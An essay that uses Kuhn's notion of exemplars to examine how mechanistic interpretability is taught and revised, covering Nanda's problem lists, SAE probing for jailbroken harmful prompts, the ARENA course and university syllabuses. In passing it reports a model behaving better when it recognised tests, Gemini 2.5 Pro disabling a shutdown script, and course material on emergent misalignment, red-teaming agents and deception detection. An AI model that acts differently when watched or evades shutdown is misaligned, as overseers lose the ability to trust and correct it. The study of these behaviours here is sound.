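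Nanda's problems are closest to Kuhn's exemplars where he asked people to repeat a known result with something changed, much as a physics student goes from the falling body to the pendulum. Several of these problems concern *indirect object identification* (IOI), the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers published a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small in 2022. In problem 3.18, the solver trains a tiny model on a simplified version of the task, works out what it learned and compares that with the published circuit. In problem 3.23, the solver repeats the modular addition analysis on a network whose neurons use a different response function.

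### What to read first

Nanda's reading advice has changed less than his list of problems. Nanda and Smith wrote an early guide to the prerequisites, beginning with linear algebra, because they thought most people wildly overestimated the skills they would need. In his list of 200 problems, Nanda recommended Olah and colleagues' "Zoom In" to anyone who did not yet know what the field was.

His 2025 guide, *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, allows a month at most for the basics. After that, he wants people to do small projects of one to five days each and work up to full ones. According to one learner's public notes on the guide, *Neel Nanda's tutorial*, the first stage involves writing a small GPT-2 from scratch, reading the 2021 framework and a review article by Ferrando and colleagues, and practising activation patching, linear probes and SAEs. So the framework was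 still near the start of the reading four years after it came out, although this learner called it "kind of too complicated for me right now."

The problems became outdated faster. In July 2024, Nanda added a note to the series saying that it was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. He noted, for example, that it did not discuss SAEs, which he considered one of the more interesting areas. In the post on superposition, *200 COP in MI*, he wrote that work on SAEs had substantially changed which problems mattered.

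Eight months later, his own team decided to put less work into SAEs.

### Testing SAEs on a practical task

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with an SAE's, so it is hard to tell how well the SAE has done. The team could not solve this problem by making better SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test that did not depend on such a list. They compared SAEs with the standard method on a task that someone with no interest in interpretability might care about.

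The task was to detect harmful intent in what a user writes to a chatbot, even when the user adds a *jailbreak*, a piece of text meant to trick the model into complying. The standard method was a linear probe on the model's activations, and the alternative was a probe that used only a few SAE features. Smith and colleagues expected the linear probe to do better on familiar prompts because it could use everything in the activations. But they thought it might also pick up accidental patterns in the training data, in which case a probe on a few interpretable features should do better on unfamiliar prompts.

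They ran the test on the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Google's Gemma 2. For training, they took harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and harmless ones from the Alpaca collection. The unfamiliar prompts came from different collections and had different jailbreaks. Both sets also included innocent prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. There were 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 in the unfamiliar set.

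Smith and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probes did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap for the single-feature probes.

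Another comparison suggests that one reason is that the SAE discarded information the probe needed. When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals, performance fell by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues also considered that harmful intent might not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle to capture it. By the end, they were no longer sure that an ideal SAE should perform better.

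SAEs could not have done much better than 0.999 on this task, but coming close would have counted in their favour, and they mostly did not. They were more useful for finding faults in the data. One of the features that best distinguished the two collections seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team cleaned up such differences before the main experiment, which probably helped the linear probe too.

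Smith and colleagues did not think their results alone justified a change of direction. They were more worried that other teams had found so few tasks on which SAEs clearly beat simpler methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for an advantage where training data was scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or unlike the test data. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. The study was not wholly independent evidence, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan were co-authors. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers admit that they were repeatedly misled by promising results until they tried harder to find a strong alternative. Anthropic researchers trying to detect misuse of biology did find a slight advantage for SAEs.

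*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has since tested SAEs more directly, using artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading SAE designs tested recovered only 7–9% of those features, while still accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Much earlier work had judged SAEs largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations, but in this test a respectable reconstruction was little evidence that the features were right.

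### The "pragmatic vision"

By the middle of 2025, Nanda had also lost hope that anyone would fully reverse-engineer a modern model. He told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". On 1 December, his team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and invited other researchers to join its change of direction.

The team wants researchers to start from a goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. They should then find a *proxy task*, something they can measure on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal, and try the simplest methods first. Those exploring out of curiosity should stop after a fixed time, ideally about two weeks, and look for a proxy task that confirms what they think they have found.

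The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour dropped unexpectedly to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers then subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the direction might contain something that causes bad behaviour, but doubts that it does.

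Another of its examples does not involve a model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction to put first. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

The team gives several reasons for abandoning full reverse engineering. SAEs still leave a large error that shows no sign of going away. Models can also compensate when a researcher disables a component, so it is hard to tell what the component was doing. The first three categories of Nanda's 2022 list cover toy models and language models as small as GPT-2 Small. The team is suspicious of both because discoveries about them may be quirks that do not carry over to larger models. It still sees room for such work but wants a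 stronger justification.

Neither the list nor the statement quite describes a supply of puzzles in Kuhn's sense. In 2022, Nanda looked for problems that a beginner could probably solve, but the test of success was often vague. A proxy task provides that test, but the team now chooses problems for their importance and expects many attempts to fail within a fortnight.

### In defence of ambition and curiosity

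Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he described as his personal opinion. He compares simple methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger, which may reveal many wrong assumptions at once. He also thinks that AGI will probably look very different from current models, and that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

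Gao argues that ambitious work does have measures of progress. A researcher can replace parts of a network with an explanation of what they do, and see how much worse the network performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones and gradually tighten them.

He offers the IOI circuit as evidence of progress. The 2022 version contained over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLP layers. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He concedes that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied the existing GPT-2.

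In the comments, one reader argued that full understanding is unattainable because a model absorbs more detail from the world than any person could hold in mind, and because nobody can answer a question about the model with certainty without ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. The reader did not see why Gao should call his approach ambitious rather than pragmatic if he would settle for explanations that are more robust than the alternatives. Another reader sided with Gao because developers who use a simple detector to correct a model may teach the model to hide what the detector picks up, and deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

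Others objected to the DeepMind team's treatment of curiosity. David Bau, who had commented on a draft of the team's statement, called his response "In Defense of Curiosity". Another critic asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of their theories before inventing them, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. The team had already acknowledged that some of the field should do curiosity-driven work, though its members disagree about how much to do. But they believe researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it.

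*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later post, criticizes the scoring. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but pragmatic researchers have to compete with people who skip it. The projects that continue will be those that win the comparison, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

### Three revisions in three years

Nanda's 2024 note is weak evidence against a canon, because a list of open problems ought to go out of date, and Kuhn expected new applications to build on old exemplars. Some of the old results are still in use. Nanda still recommends the 2021 framework to beginners in his guide, and Gao still measures progress against the IOI circuit.

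The retreat from SAEs was also fairly ordinary. Researchers proposed a tool, worked on it for a couple of years and found that a simpler one worked better on the tasks they tried. Smith and colleagues reported that a prediction had failed, and they kept using SAEs to explore data. If SAEs had been part of a canon, they had joined it very recently.

The third revision is harder to reconcile with a canon, because it concerns what counts as success. The DeepMind team wants to judge even reverse engineering by how much it helps with practical tasks, while Gao wants to judge it by how faithfully an explanation reproduces the network. Kuhn would have seen such an argument over standards as a sign that a paradigm was missing or in trouble. The DeepMind team says reverse engineering should be "one bet among many, not the dominant paradigm", which at least suggests it was once dominant.

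By Kuhn's test of who reads whose drafts, these researchers are still one community, and they disagree about its purpose. Gao thanked Nanda for comments on his draft, and both Gao and the DeepMind team thanked Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. These acknowledgements weigh against the milder interpretation that some specialists simply moved to a neighbouring field and left the old one's standards as they were. That interpretation has some support, because the team says its new proposal is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) treats pragmatic interpretability as a separate agenda.

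Neither side seems to have changed its position in 2026. "AlgZoo", published in January, collects uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, so people are still setting problems much like Nanda's algorithmic ones. Nanda was on a Google DeepMind podcast in July. According to *Lessons from Neel Nanda*, a collection of quotations, he said that understanding the "psychology" of language models was becoming more important, but that people should perhaps be more realistic about understanding all the messy details.

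## The ARENA course: what it drills and how it has changed

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp in London for people who want to do technical work on AI safety. Each edition takes about thirty people for four or five weeks. They spend most days coding in pairs, and anyone else can work through the same exercises online. Several of the interpretability exercises began as tutorials by Nanda.

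One week of ARENA covers transformers and interpretability. The aim is for participants to learn some of the methods for analysing a model's internals and to "replicate the results from key interpretability papers." Like the physics students Kuhn described, they learn from problems that somebody has already solved. The course has run often enough since 2023 that we can see which problems its organisers have kept.

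### Where the course came from

Callum McDougall, who set the sorted-list challenge, founded ARENA. Its second edition, ARENA 2.0, ran for six weeks in May and June 2023. In their report on it, O'Rourke and McDougall trace the curriculum to two earlier courses, Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum and the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB). Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, ran MLAB to teach people the necessary engineering skills. ARENA inherited many of MLAB's exercises and its principle that people should learn these skills by using them.

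In 2023, interpretability and the transformers it studies took up eight of the 24 days of taught material, and participants rated that part of the course most highly. O'Rourke and McDougall still thought interpretability had taken up too much time. They understood the emphasis, since researchers in the field find out quickly whether an idea works, there are many open problems, and beginners can start without much background or computing power. But they also thought interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because courses like ARENA had produced so much material about it. If they are right, the number of newcomers who choose the field reflects the supply of exercises as well as the quality of the problems.

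### How a paper becomes an exercise

*How ARENA course material gets made* describes three stages. The developer finds code that already runs, uses it to reproduce a paper's main results, and then breaks the code up into exercises. Reproducing the results can take one intense weekend.

Much of what students see comes from difficulties the developer had while replicating the original work. Anything that delayed the replication is likely to become a hint. While replicating the work on indirect object identification, the developer had to write several versions of one technique, some of them complicated, so made the simplest version the first exercise. In the superposition material, the original code calculated a useful quantity inside a plotting function, and the developer moved that calculation into a separate exercise.

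ARENA students know before they begin what they are expected to learn and produce. Each part of the material opens with a list of learning objectives, usually three to six. An exercise typically supplies a function's name, a description of its inputs and outputs, and an empty space for the code. Tests then check that the function behaves as expected. Students can also see the solutions, along with the graphs and numbers they should produce. The developer tries to end each part with a satisfying result, such as a plot, and not just a passed test.

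Like the textbooks Kuhn described, ARENA's exercises leave out most of the searching that led to a result. Someone who reproduces a result this way learns the accepted steps but gets less practice at deciding which step to try next.

### Finding induction heads

Participants begin their interpretability work with induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. Elhage and colleagues described them in 2021. The exercise uses a transformer with two layers of 12 attention heads each and no MLP layers, and participants have to work out which of the 24 heads are induction heads.

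To look for them, the student gives the model 50 random *tokens* (words or word fragments), followed by the same 50 in the same order. Ordinary text works poorly for this because a model can often guess the next word from grammar or common phrases. A start marker is at position 0, the random tokens are at positions 1 to 50, and their copies are at positions 51 to 100.

The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. In the first half of the sequence, the model can only guess, so the right token would get a probability of about 1 in 50,000. Researchers usually take the natural logarithm, which is −10.8. In the second half, a model that can recognise the repetition should do far better, and this one does. The student now knows that something in the model is copying, but not which heads are responsible.

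Suppose the tokens at positions 20 and 21 are "blue" and "piano", and they appear again at positions 70 and 71. When the model reaches the second "blue", an induction head should attend to the first "piano", because it followed "blue" the first time. "Piano" is at position 21, which is 49 positions back from 70. When a sequence of length L is repeated, this distance is L − 1 for every token in the second half.

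The student writes a function that measures the share of attention each head gives to the position 49 places back, averaged over the second half of the sequence. At position 70, a head can see 71 positions, including its own, so one that spread its attention evenly would give each about 0.014. If the student counts heads that average more than 0.4, two qualify, both in the second layer.

None of the induction heads is in the first layer, because they need information from an earlier layer. A head at the second "blue" can recognise "piano" as the right place to look only if something at that position records that "blue" came just before. A *previous-token head* in the first layer supplies this record by copying information from each token to the next one. The induction head then attends to a position whose record matches the current token. Students go on to check this account in the weights,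 using the QK and OV circuits from the 2021 framework.

This is a puzzle in Kuhn's sense. The student can expect to find an answer, and the test of success is close to the field's definition of an induction head. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, formally defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token, and must make the model more likely to predict the token it attends to.

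The exercise also works as an exemplar, because it prepares students to look for the same thing in a larger model. Wang describes doing this for Hilton's curriculum in *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*. It took about eight hours, most of them spent on ARENA's material.

Later work by Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads also use what came before the earlier copy, which helps them select among several copies with different continuations. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* separates token heads, which copy tokens, from concept heads, which copy meanings. Disabling the token heads in the language model Llama-2-7b left it unable to copy nonsense, while disabling the concept heads made it much worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. Disabling either group alone had little effect on copying English words, presumably because the other group could still copy them.

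The ARENA exercise uses random tokens, which have no meaning to copy, so it is well suited to finding the first group but would probably miss much of what the second does. Neither study invalidates the exercise. Kuhn expected scientists to refine an exemplar as they applied it to harder cases, and both studies start from the idea of an induction head.

### Recovering the circuit for indirect object identification

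The next exercise is about GPT-2 Small, a real language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Researchers at Redwood published its circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in 2022. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda thought it was maybe the third example of a well-understood circuit in a real model.

The ARENA version was developed from TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook in which Nanda tries to replicate the Redwood analysis. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

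Students first need a measure of how well the model does. The model gives every token a score, called a *logit*, which is then converted into a probability. The student subtracts the logit for the wrong name, "John", from the logit for the right one, "Mary". This *logit difference* averages 3.55 over the eight prompts in the notebook. Since e^3.55 is about 35, the model typically gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

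The second step is activation patching. The student changes the second "John" to "Mary", so that "John" becomes the right answer. The prompts come in matching pairs, so the average logit difference, still calculated as the original answer minus the other name, is now −3.55. The student then runs the changed prompts again while restoring one activation from the original run, and scores the result:

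score = (patched difference − changed difference) / (original difference − changed difference)

A score of 0 means that restoring the activation had no effect, and a score of 1 means that it brought back the original behaviour completely. If restoring an activation raises the difference from −3.55 to 1.42, the score is 4.97 / 7.10, or 0.70, so that activation must carry much of the information about which name to choose.

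Students repeat this for every layer and every position in the sentence, and plot the scores as a grid. The only position that matters is the second "John" in the early layers and the final word "to" in the last few. Something in the middle of the network must have moved the information from one to the other, and students then patch individual heads to find out what.

Students write code for *path patching*, which changes only what one component receives from another. This shows whether one head affects another directly or through some third component, which activation patching cannot show. Most of the developer's work on these exercises went into this technique. By the end, students can reproduce a chart from the original paper that shows how much each head contributes to the circuit.

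The circuit they recover has three main stages:

1. Some heads notice that "John" has already appeared. They include induction heads, which get help from previous-token heads, much as in the two-layer model.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they steer later heads away from "John".
3. *Name mover heads* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

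The whole circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. A few of them make the right answer less likely. Eight are backups that do little until a researcher disables the name movers, then take over part of their work.

### How faithful is the circuit?

The Redwood team wanted to show that these 26 heads could do the task without the others. They replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with an average and measured the logit difference again. It fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. The team called this property *faithfulness*.

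The result depends on which sentences the team averaged over. They used sentences of the same form that mentioned three different names, so the averages still carried the information that somebody was giving something to somebody, and the 26 heads only had to supply the right name. Their task would have been harder if the rest of the network had contained less useful information.

In 2024, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found that the faithfulness scores of published circuits were highly sensitive to such choices, which researchers often treat as details. For example, researchers can replace an activation with an average or with one from a different prompt, and they can switch off whole heads or only the connections between them. Miller and his colleagues concluded that a score partly reflects how the researchers ran the test.

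The backup heads are also a problem because they can hide the effect of disabling an important head. The Redwood team discovered this themselves. Their tests also suggested that the circuit was incomplete, because removing certain groups of heads affected the circuit and the full model quite differently.

Kuhn's builder of a wavelength meter could justify its readings from accepted theory, but interpretability researchers have no such theory of faithfulness. An ARENA student who reproduces the chart has followed the Redwood team's procedure correctly, but that doesn't show that 87% is the right figure, or that there is one.

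ARENA kept the exercise in the course despite the criticism. It used the IOI notebook as the sample of its material in its 2023 call for applicants, and again in the calls for the fifth, sixth, seventh and ninth editions. In the later calls, ARENA suggests that participants could spend their final week applying the method to other circuits or improving path patching, which is very close to what Kuhn meant by normal science.

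### Five features in two dimensions

The exercises on superposition follow a 2022 paper by Anthropic researchers, *Toy Models of Superposition*. The student trains a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. The network represents only two of the features if several are usually present at once, but if they rarely occur together, it represents all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

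Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so their features interfere with each other by cos 72°, or 0.31. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and only one is present. The network multiplies the overlap between arrows by a constant, adds a negative bias, and sets anything below zero to zero. With a constant of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, the feature that is present comes out as 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its two neighbours come out as 1.447 × 0.31 − 0.447, which is 0. The two arrows on the far side give negative numbers, which also become 0, so the network recovers all five values.

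When two features that are not neighbours appear together, the same settings wrongly output 0 for both and 0.447 for the absent feature between them. The network can therefore store extra features only if such combinations are rare.

Students later train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on this network's two numbers and see it find all five features. The demonstration is satisfying because the features are known in advance, but for the same reason it gives students little idea of how well an SAE works on a language model. Most of the leading SAE designs did far worse in the 2026 test on larger artificial data.

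### What stayed and what arrived

The table below compares four editions. It draws on ARENA's summary of the 2023 material, its reports on the two editions in the first half of 2026, and its call for applicants to the ninth edition, scheduled for October and November 2026.

| Topic | 2.0 (May 2023) | 7.0 (January 2026) | 8.0 (May 2026) | 9.0 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Compulsory | Listed | Listed | Listed |
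| Indirect object identification | Optional | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Superposition | Optional | Listed | Listed | Optional exercise only |
| Sparse autoencoders | Not listed | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Linear probes | Not listed | Listed | New exercises | Listed |
| Activation oracles | Not listed | Not listed | New | Not listed |
| Attribution graphs | Not listed | Not listed | New | Not listed |
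| Alignment Science chapter | No | No | New | Some of its topics |

Induction heads and the IOI circuit appear in all four columns. The IOI circuit's place in the course is more secure than in 2023, when it was one of several optional two-day projects. The 2023 course also covered networks trained to classify strings of brackets, which are not in the 2026 lists. Networks trained on modular arithmetic are still an option in the call for the ninth edition.

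SAEs had a much shorter run. ARENA added them for its third edition and greatly expanded the exercises for its fourth, in autumn 2024. SAEs were still in the course more than a year after Nanda's team at Google DeepMind decided to put less work into them. By the call for the ninth edition, ARENA had dropped SAEs from its list of topics and added "pragmatic interpretability". This is weaker evidence than a deleted chapter would be, because a short list for applicants may leave out exercises that are still in the online material, but it does show what the organisers now choose to advertise.

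Most of the other changes came in February 2026, when McDougall finished what ARENA called the biggest ever expansion of its material. The interpretability chapter gained three sets of exercises:

- Linear probes were already on the list of topics in January, and one group of participants had used them for a final project in 2023. In the new exercises, students look for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. They also repeat an attempt by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to detect deception with a probe.
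- An *activation oracle* is a language model with extra training that allows it to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Students build the code that feeds it the activations, and use it to look for differences between a model before and after further training.
- For attribution graphs, students write their own code to trace and prune the influences between features before they use the standard software.

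The Alignment Science chapter is entirely new, and only part of it concerns a model's internals. In one of its five exercise sets, students interfere with the activation directions that correspond to a model's persona, such as that of a helpful assistant. In another, they have a model rewrite steps in its written reasoning to see which ones most affect the answer. A third set covers *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example behaves badly in general. Students also build an AI agent that questions another model to provoke harmful answers. In the remaining set, they investigate whether worrying behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, has a more innocent explanation.

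McDougall intended most of this new material to require very little of the old. He recommends that everyone build a transformer first, but says the introduction to interpretability is useful only for some of the exercise sets. Unlike a physics student, who would have trouble with pendulums after skipping falling bodies, an ARENA student can apparently learn to work with reasoning models or personas without having found an induction head.

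### What participants reported

ARENA surveys its participants at the start and end of the course and asks them to rate their own skills out of 10. These are the results from ARENA's seventh edition and ARENA's eighth:

| | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 29 | 26 |
| Skill in interpretability, before and after | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 or 6.3 |
| Confidence in identifying circuits, before and after | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
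| Interpretability was their favourite part | 15 | 9 |

The report on ARENA 8.0 gives the final skill rating as 6.4 in its summary and 6.3 in the account of the week itself.

In both editions, participants felt more confident about identifying circuits than about interpretability in general. The other subjects show the same pattern. In ARENA 7.0, for example, participants rated their skill in reinforcement learning at 7.0 and their confidence in building one particular kind of learning agent at 9.3. People probably feel more confident about a task they have recently done, so the gap doesn't show that a few exemplars in interpretability are clearer than the field around them.

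Interpretability was still the most popular part of the course in the summer, when nine people chose it and eight chose reinforcement learning. Some participants reported that they or others had got through only about half of the week's material. One participant asked whether ARENA should put less emphasis on mechanistic interpretability "in light of shifting industry priorities." One comment from 26 people doesn't show a trend, but Nanda's team had raised the same doubt six months earlier.

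None of these numbers measures agreement. ARENA admits that self-assessment is an imperfect way to measure skill, and it would be a worse way to measure consensus. In its published questions, ARENA does not ask participants whether the IOI circuit is a good explanation, or what would count as a better one. Participants' increased confidence doesn't show that the field agrees, because a student of any of the rival schools of optics before Newton would also have become more confident in that school's methods.

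Other courses that use the same exercises also don't add much independent support. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* took content from ARENA for its 2025 bootcamp, and the organisers of ML4Good asked to use some in 2023. The exercises have clearly been useful to people outside ARENA. But three courses teaching the IOI circuit from one set of notebooks may reflect only one decision that the circuit was worth teaching.

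### Does ARENA train people the way Kuhn described?

One of O'Rourke and McDougall's three goals for the 2023 ARENA course fits Kuhn's account badly. They wanted to help participants form their own views about different approaches to making AI safe, so they organised reading groups and talks. They found success hard to measure because "there isn't really a 'correct' belief here." This seems closer to Kuhn's picture of how people learn the social sciences. However, the rival approaches were mostly alternatives to interpretability, such as training models with human feedback, so the course could encourage participants to form their own views about them and still teach everyone the same interpretability.

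The way the developer chooses topics is a bigger problem. Apart from the groundwork, the developer wants exercises to cover "a currently active area of research." ARENA has no exercises on *causal tracing*, an influential method for locating where a model stores facts, partly because it didn't meet this criterion. Physics courses, by contrast, still teach pendulums, although hardly anyone does research on them. If ARENA drops a result because researchers have moved on, its syllabus reflects what they are working on as much as what they have established.

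ARENA says it revises its course often because leading techniques in AI safety "can become obsolete within a matter of months." This may be true of SAEs and activation oracles, but not of induction heads and the IOI circuit, which ARENA has taught for more than three years even as the models most researchers study have changed many times. The course seems to have a small core of two or three old results and a much larger set of methods that changes more often.

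The exercises on failed experiments are mostly compatible with Kuhn's account of science. In the material on emergent misalignment, students have to find out why an attempt at *steering* (changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations) went wrong. This is an unusual exercise, since textbooks tend to show successes. But students are supposed to look for a mistake in how somebody applied the method, not to ask whether steering makes sense at all, and Kuhn thought scientists treat failures this way during normal science. The exercise on shutdown resistance is more open, because students have to decide what kind of explanation the behaviour needs.

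If Kuhn was right that people learn exemplars by working through them, it matters whether students or AI systems do the exercises. Earlier editions of the course advised students not to let an AI system write their code, because they needed to go through the matrix multiplications in an attention head themselves. In 2026, McDougall changed his mind about much of this. He now generally recommends that more people go through the material faster with language models and do only the exercises that seem worthwhile.

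He still thinks some of the old advice holds, and an experienced student may lose little by skipping an exercise in plotting graphs. A beginner is less able to tell which exercises matter. Kuhn's students thought they had understood the chapter until they tried the problems, and someone who reads a correct solution from an AI model could easily make the same mistake. Participants in ARENA 8.0 estimated that they would have needed 2.4 weeks to learn the interpretability material on their own, down from 3.2 weeks in the previous edition. Better AI assistants might be part of the reason, but ARENA does not explain the drop, and its surveys do not compare people who wrote the code with people who had it written for them.

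## University courses in interpretability

University courses are a better test of whether teachers independently choose the same material than courses that borrow ARENA's notebooks, because the people who run them usually write their own reading lists. This section compares five courses, held at Northeastern, Berkeley, MIT, Tel Aviv and Stanford between October 2025 and the summer of 2026. The sample is small and unrepresentative. All five syllabuses are public and in English, four are from American universities, and several of the teachers are prominent researchers who assign their own work.

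### From a lamp to the burden of proof

David Bau's course at Northeastern recruits people from outside computer science. Each team includes a PhD student from another field, one or more students of computer science or machine learning, and a mentor from Bau's lab. Each team's assignment is a publishable paper on how language models represent a concept from the outside student's field (Northeastern University, 2026). Northeastern University's *Week 0*, the notes for the first class, suggests burden of proof in law, harmonic relationships in music and conservation laws in physics.

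The notes start with a network that generates pictures of bedrooms. Bau and his colleagues generated a picture of a bedroom with a lamp and marked the pixels that the lamp lit up. They removed each of 9,000 neurons in turn, regenerated the picture and ranked the neurons by their effect on the marked pixels. The top neuron turned lights on and off in many other bedrooms, even though the network was never trained on pictures of the same room both with the light on and with it off.

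Given pairs like "arrive:depart" and "small:big", a language model infers the pattern and answers with opposites. Todd and colleagues extracted an activation pattern from the model's attention heads as it did this, and called it a *function vector*. When they inserted the vector while the model was processing "The word 'fast' means", the model answered "slow", although nothing in the new prompt called for an opposite.

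The notes describe the two experiments as directly analogous, then cover similar work on facts and on what characters in a story believe. This resembles the way Huygens extended Galileo's work on the pendulum. Bau's students are supposed to extend the work themselves to a concept that nobody has tried.

Student teams learn a method on most Tuesdays and present their progress on Thursdays. The first method is the *logit lens*, which converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. The course then covers steering, building test questions, the geometry of activations, causal interventions, probes, attribution to words in the prompt, and circuits. By spring break, each team should have run causal experiments and trained a probe for its concept. Teams spend much of the last month on writing and peer review.

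Unlike Kuhn's students, students in Bau's course have no guarantee that their problem has a solution. They look for "signs of life" in a model before they commit to a concept, but the model may not represent the concept in a form they can find. The course counts a rigorous negative result as a success, and the notes leave the question of how anyone would know they had found a concept to class discussion.

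### When is the evidence weak?

UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) is a graduate reading group organised by the statistician Will Fithian with the philosopher Wes Holliday and the statistics student Sean Richardson. One objective is to teach participants to recognise when interpretability evidence is "strong, weak, or misleading."

The course begins with the purpose of interpretability. The readings for this part are a review article, two papers on language models and the brain, "Zoom In" (which UC Berkeley calls a "canonical introduction") and two essays in which Nanda argues for more modest goals. The next nine weeks cover methods, from causal interventions and steering to SAEs and attribution graphs. In the last two weeks, participants read about how a trained model could deceive its developers and about language models that coordinate to write false explanations of a network's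 features.

Two of the methods test explanations. In *causal scrubbing*, researchers replace the activations that should be irrelevant according to an explanation with activations from other inputs, and check that the model still behaves the same way. *Causal abstraction* is a more general theory of when a simple description matches what a network does.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that it adds the first two and stores the result in a particular group of neurons. To test this, we run the network on 2 + 3 + 4, but replace those neurons' activations with the ones from a run on 5 + 1 + 7. If the claim is right, the network should now answer 10, which is 6 from the second run plus 4 from the first. If it still answers 9, the claim is wrong. One answer of 10 might be luck, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. A probe that could read 6 from those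 neurons would be weaker evidence, since it wouldn't show that the network uses the 6.

Bau's students also learn that a probe may be memorising words. Researchers test for this with a *control task*, in which they give each word an arbitrary label and train a probe to predict it. If the probe learns the arbitrary labels about as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

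To get credit for the Berkeley course, participants must attend regularly and do a group project. They can replicate a method, invent one or criticise an argument for why interpretability would make AI safer. UC Berkeley recommends the 2025 paper on open problems as a source of ideas, and would rather see "an interesting question partially answered than a boring question fully resolved." Each group has to state in its proposal what success would look like, which physics students rarely have to do because the problem set already specifies it.

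### One week at MIT

MIT AI Alignment, a student group, covers interpretability in one week of its eight-week introduction to AI safety, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). The course has no work outside the weekly meetings.

The reading for MAIA's *Week 6* starts with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on why it matters to understand a model's internals. It then covers Anthropic's attribution graphs and *natural language autoencoders*, a newer technique for describing in words what a model represents but does not output. The last reading is Nanda's argument that interpretability will never reliably catch a deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among several. By the end, participants should be able to give the strongest case for and against relying on interpretability to detect deception.

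The older work has moved down the reading list. The 2022 paper on superposition and Anthropic's first large SAE papers are now "further readings", below eight recommended ones, at least four of which come from Anthropic. The programme also changes quickly. In the spring, MAIA summarised the week as attribution graphs, probes, and several kinds of testing and auditing. In the summer, it kept the first two and added natural language autoencoders and the problem of models that can detect that they are being tested.

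### Exercises in Tel Aviv, replications at Stanford

Geva and Gottesman (2025) published coding exercises with solutions for the first five weeks of their Tel Aviv University course, *Interpretability of Large Language Models*. The exercises cover background material, probes and ways to inspect activations, then attention heads and MLP layers. The remaining weeks, which have no exercises, start with neurons and the question "are they the right unit?" They then cover features, circuits, how models keep track of who has which property, factual recall and how mechanisms form during training. Most weeks have two main papers, which students discuss in assigned roles, and the course ends with project presentations.

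Stanford first offered its course in spring 2026 and received more than 200 applications (Stanford, 2026). The first five weeks are mostly lectures built around interactive notebooks. The lectures begin with a model's behaviour, then cover probes, causal methods, steering and causal abstraction. Guest lecturers, including Bau, Nanda and Lindsey, take over after that.

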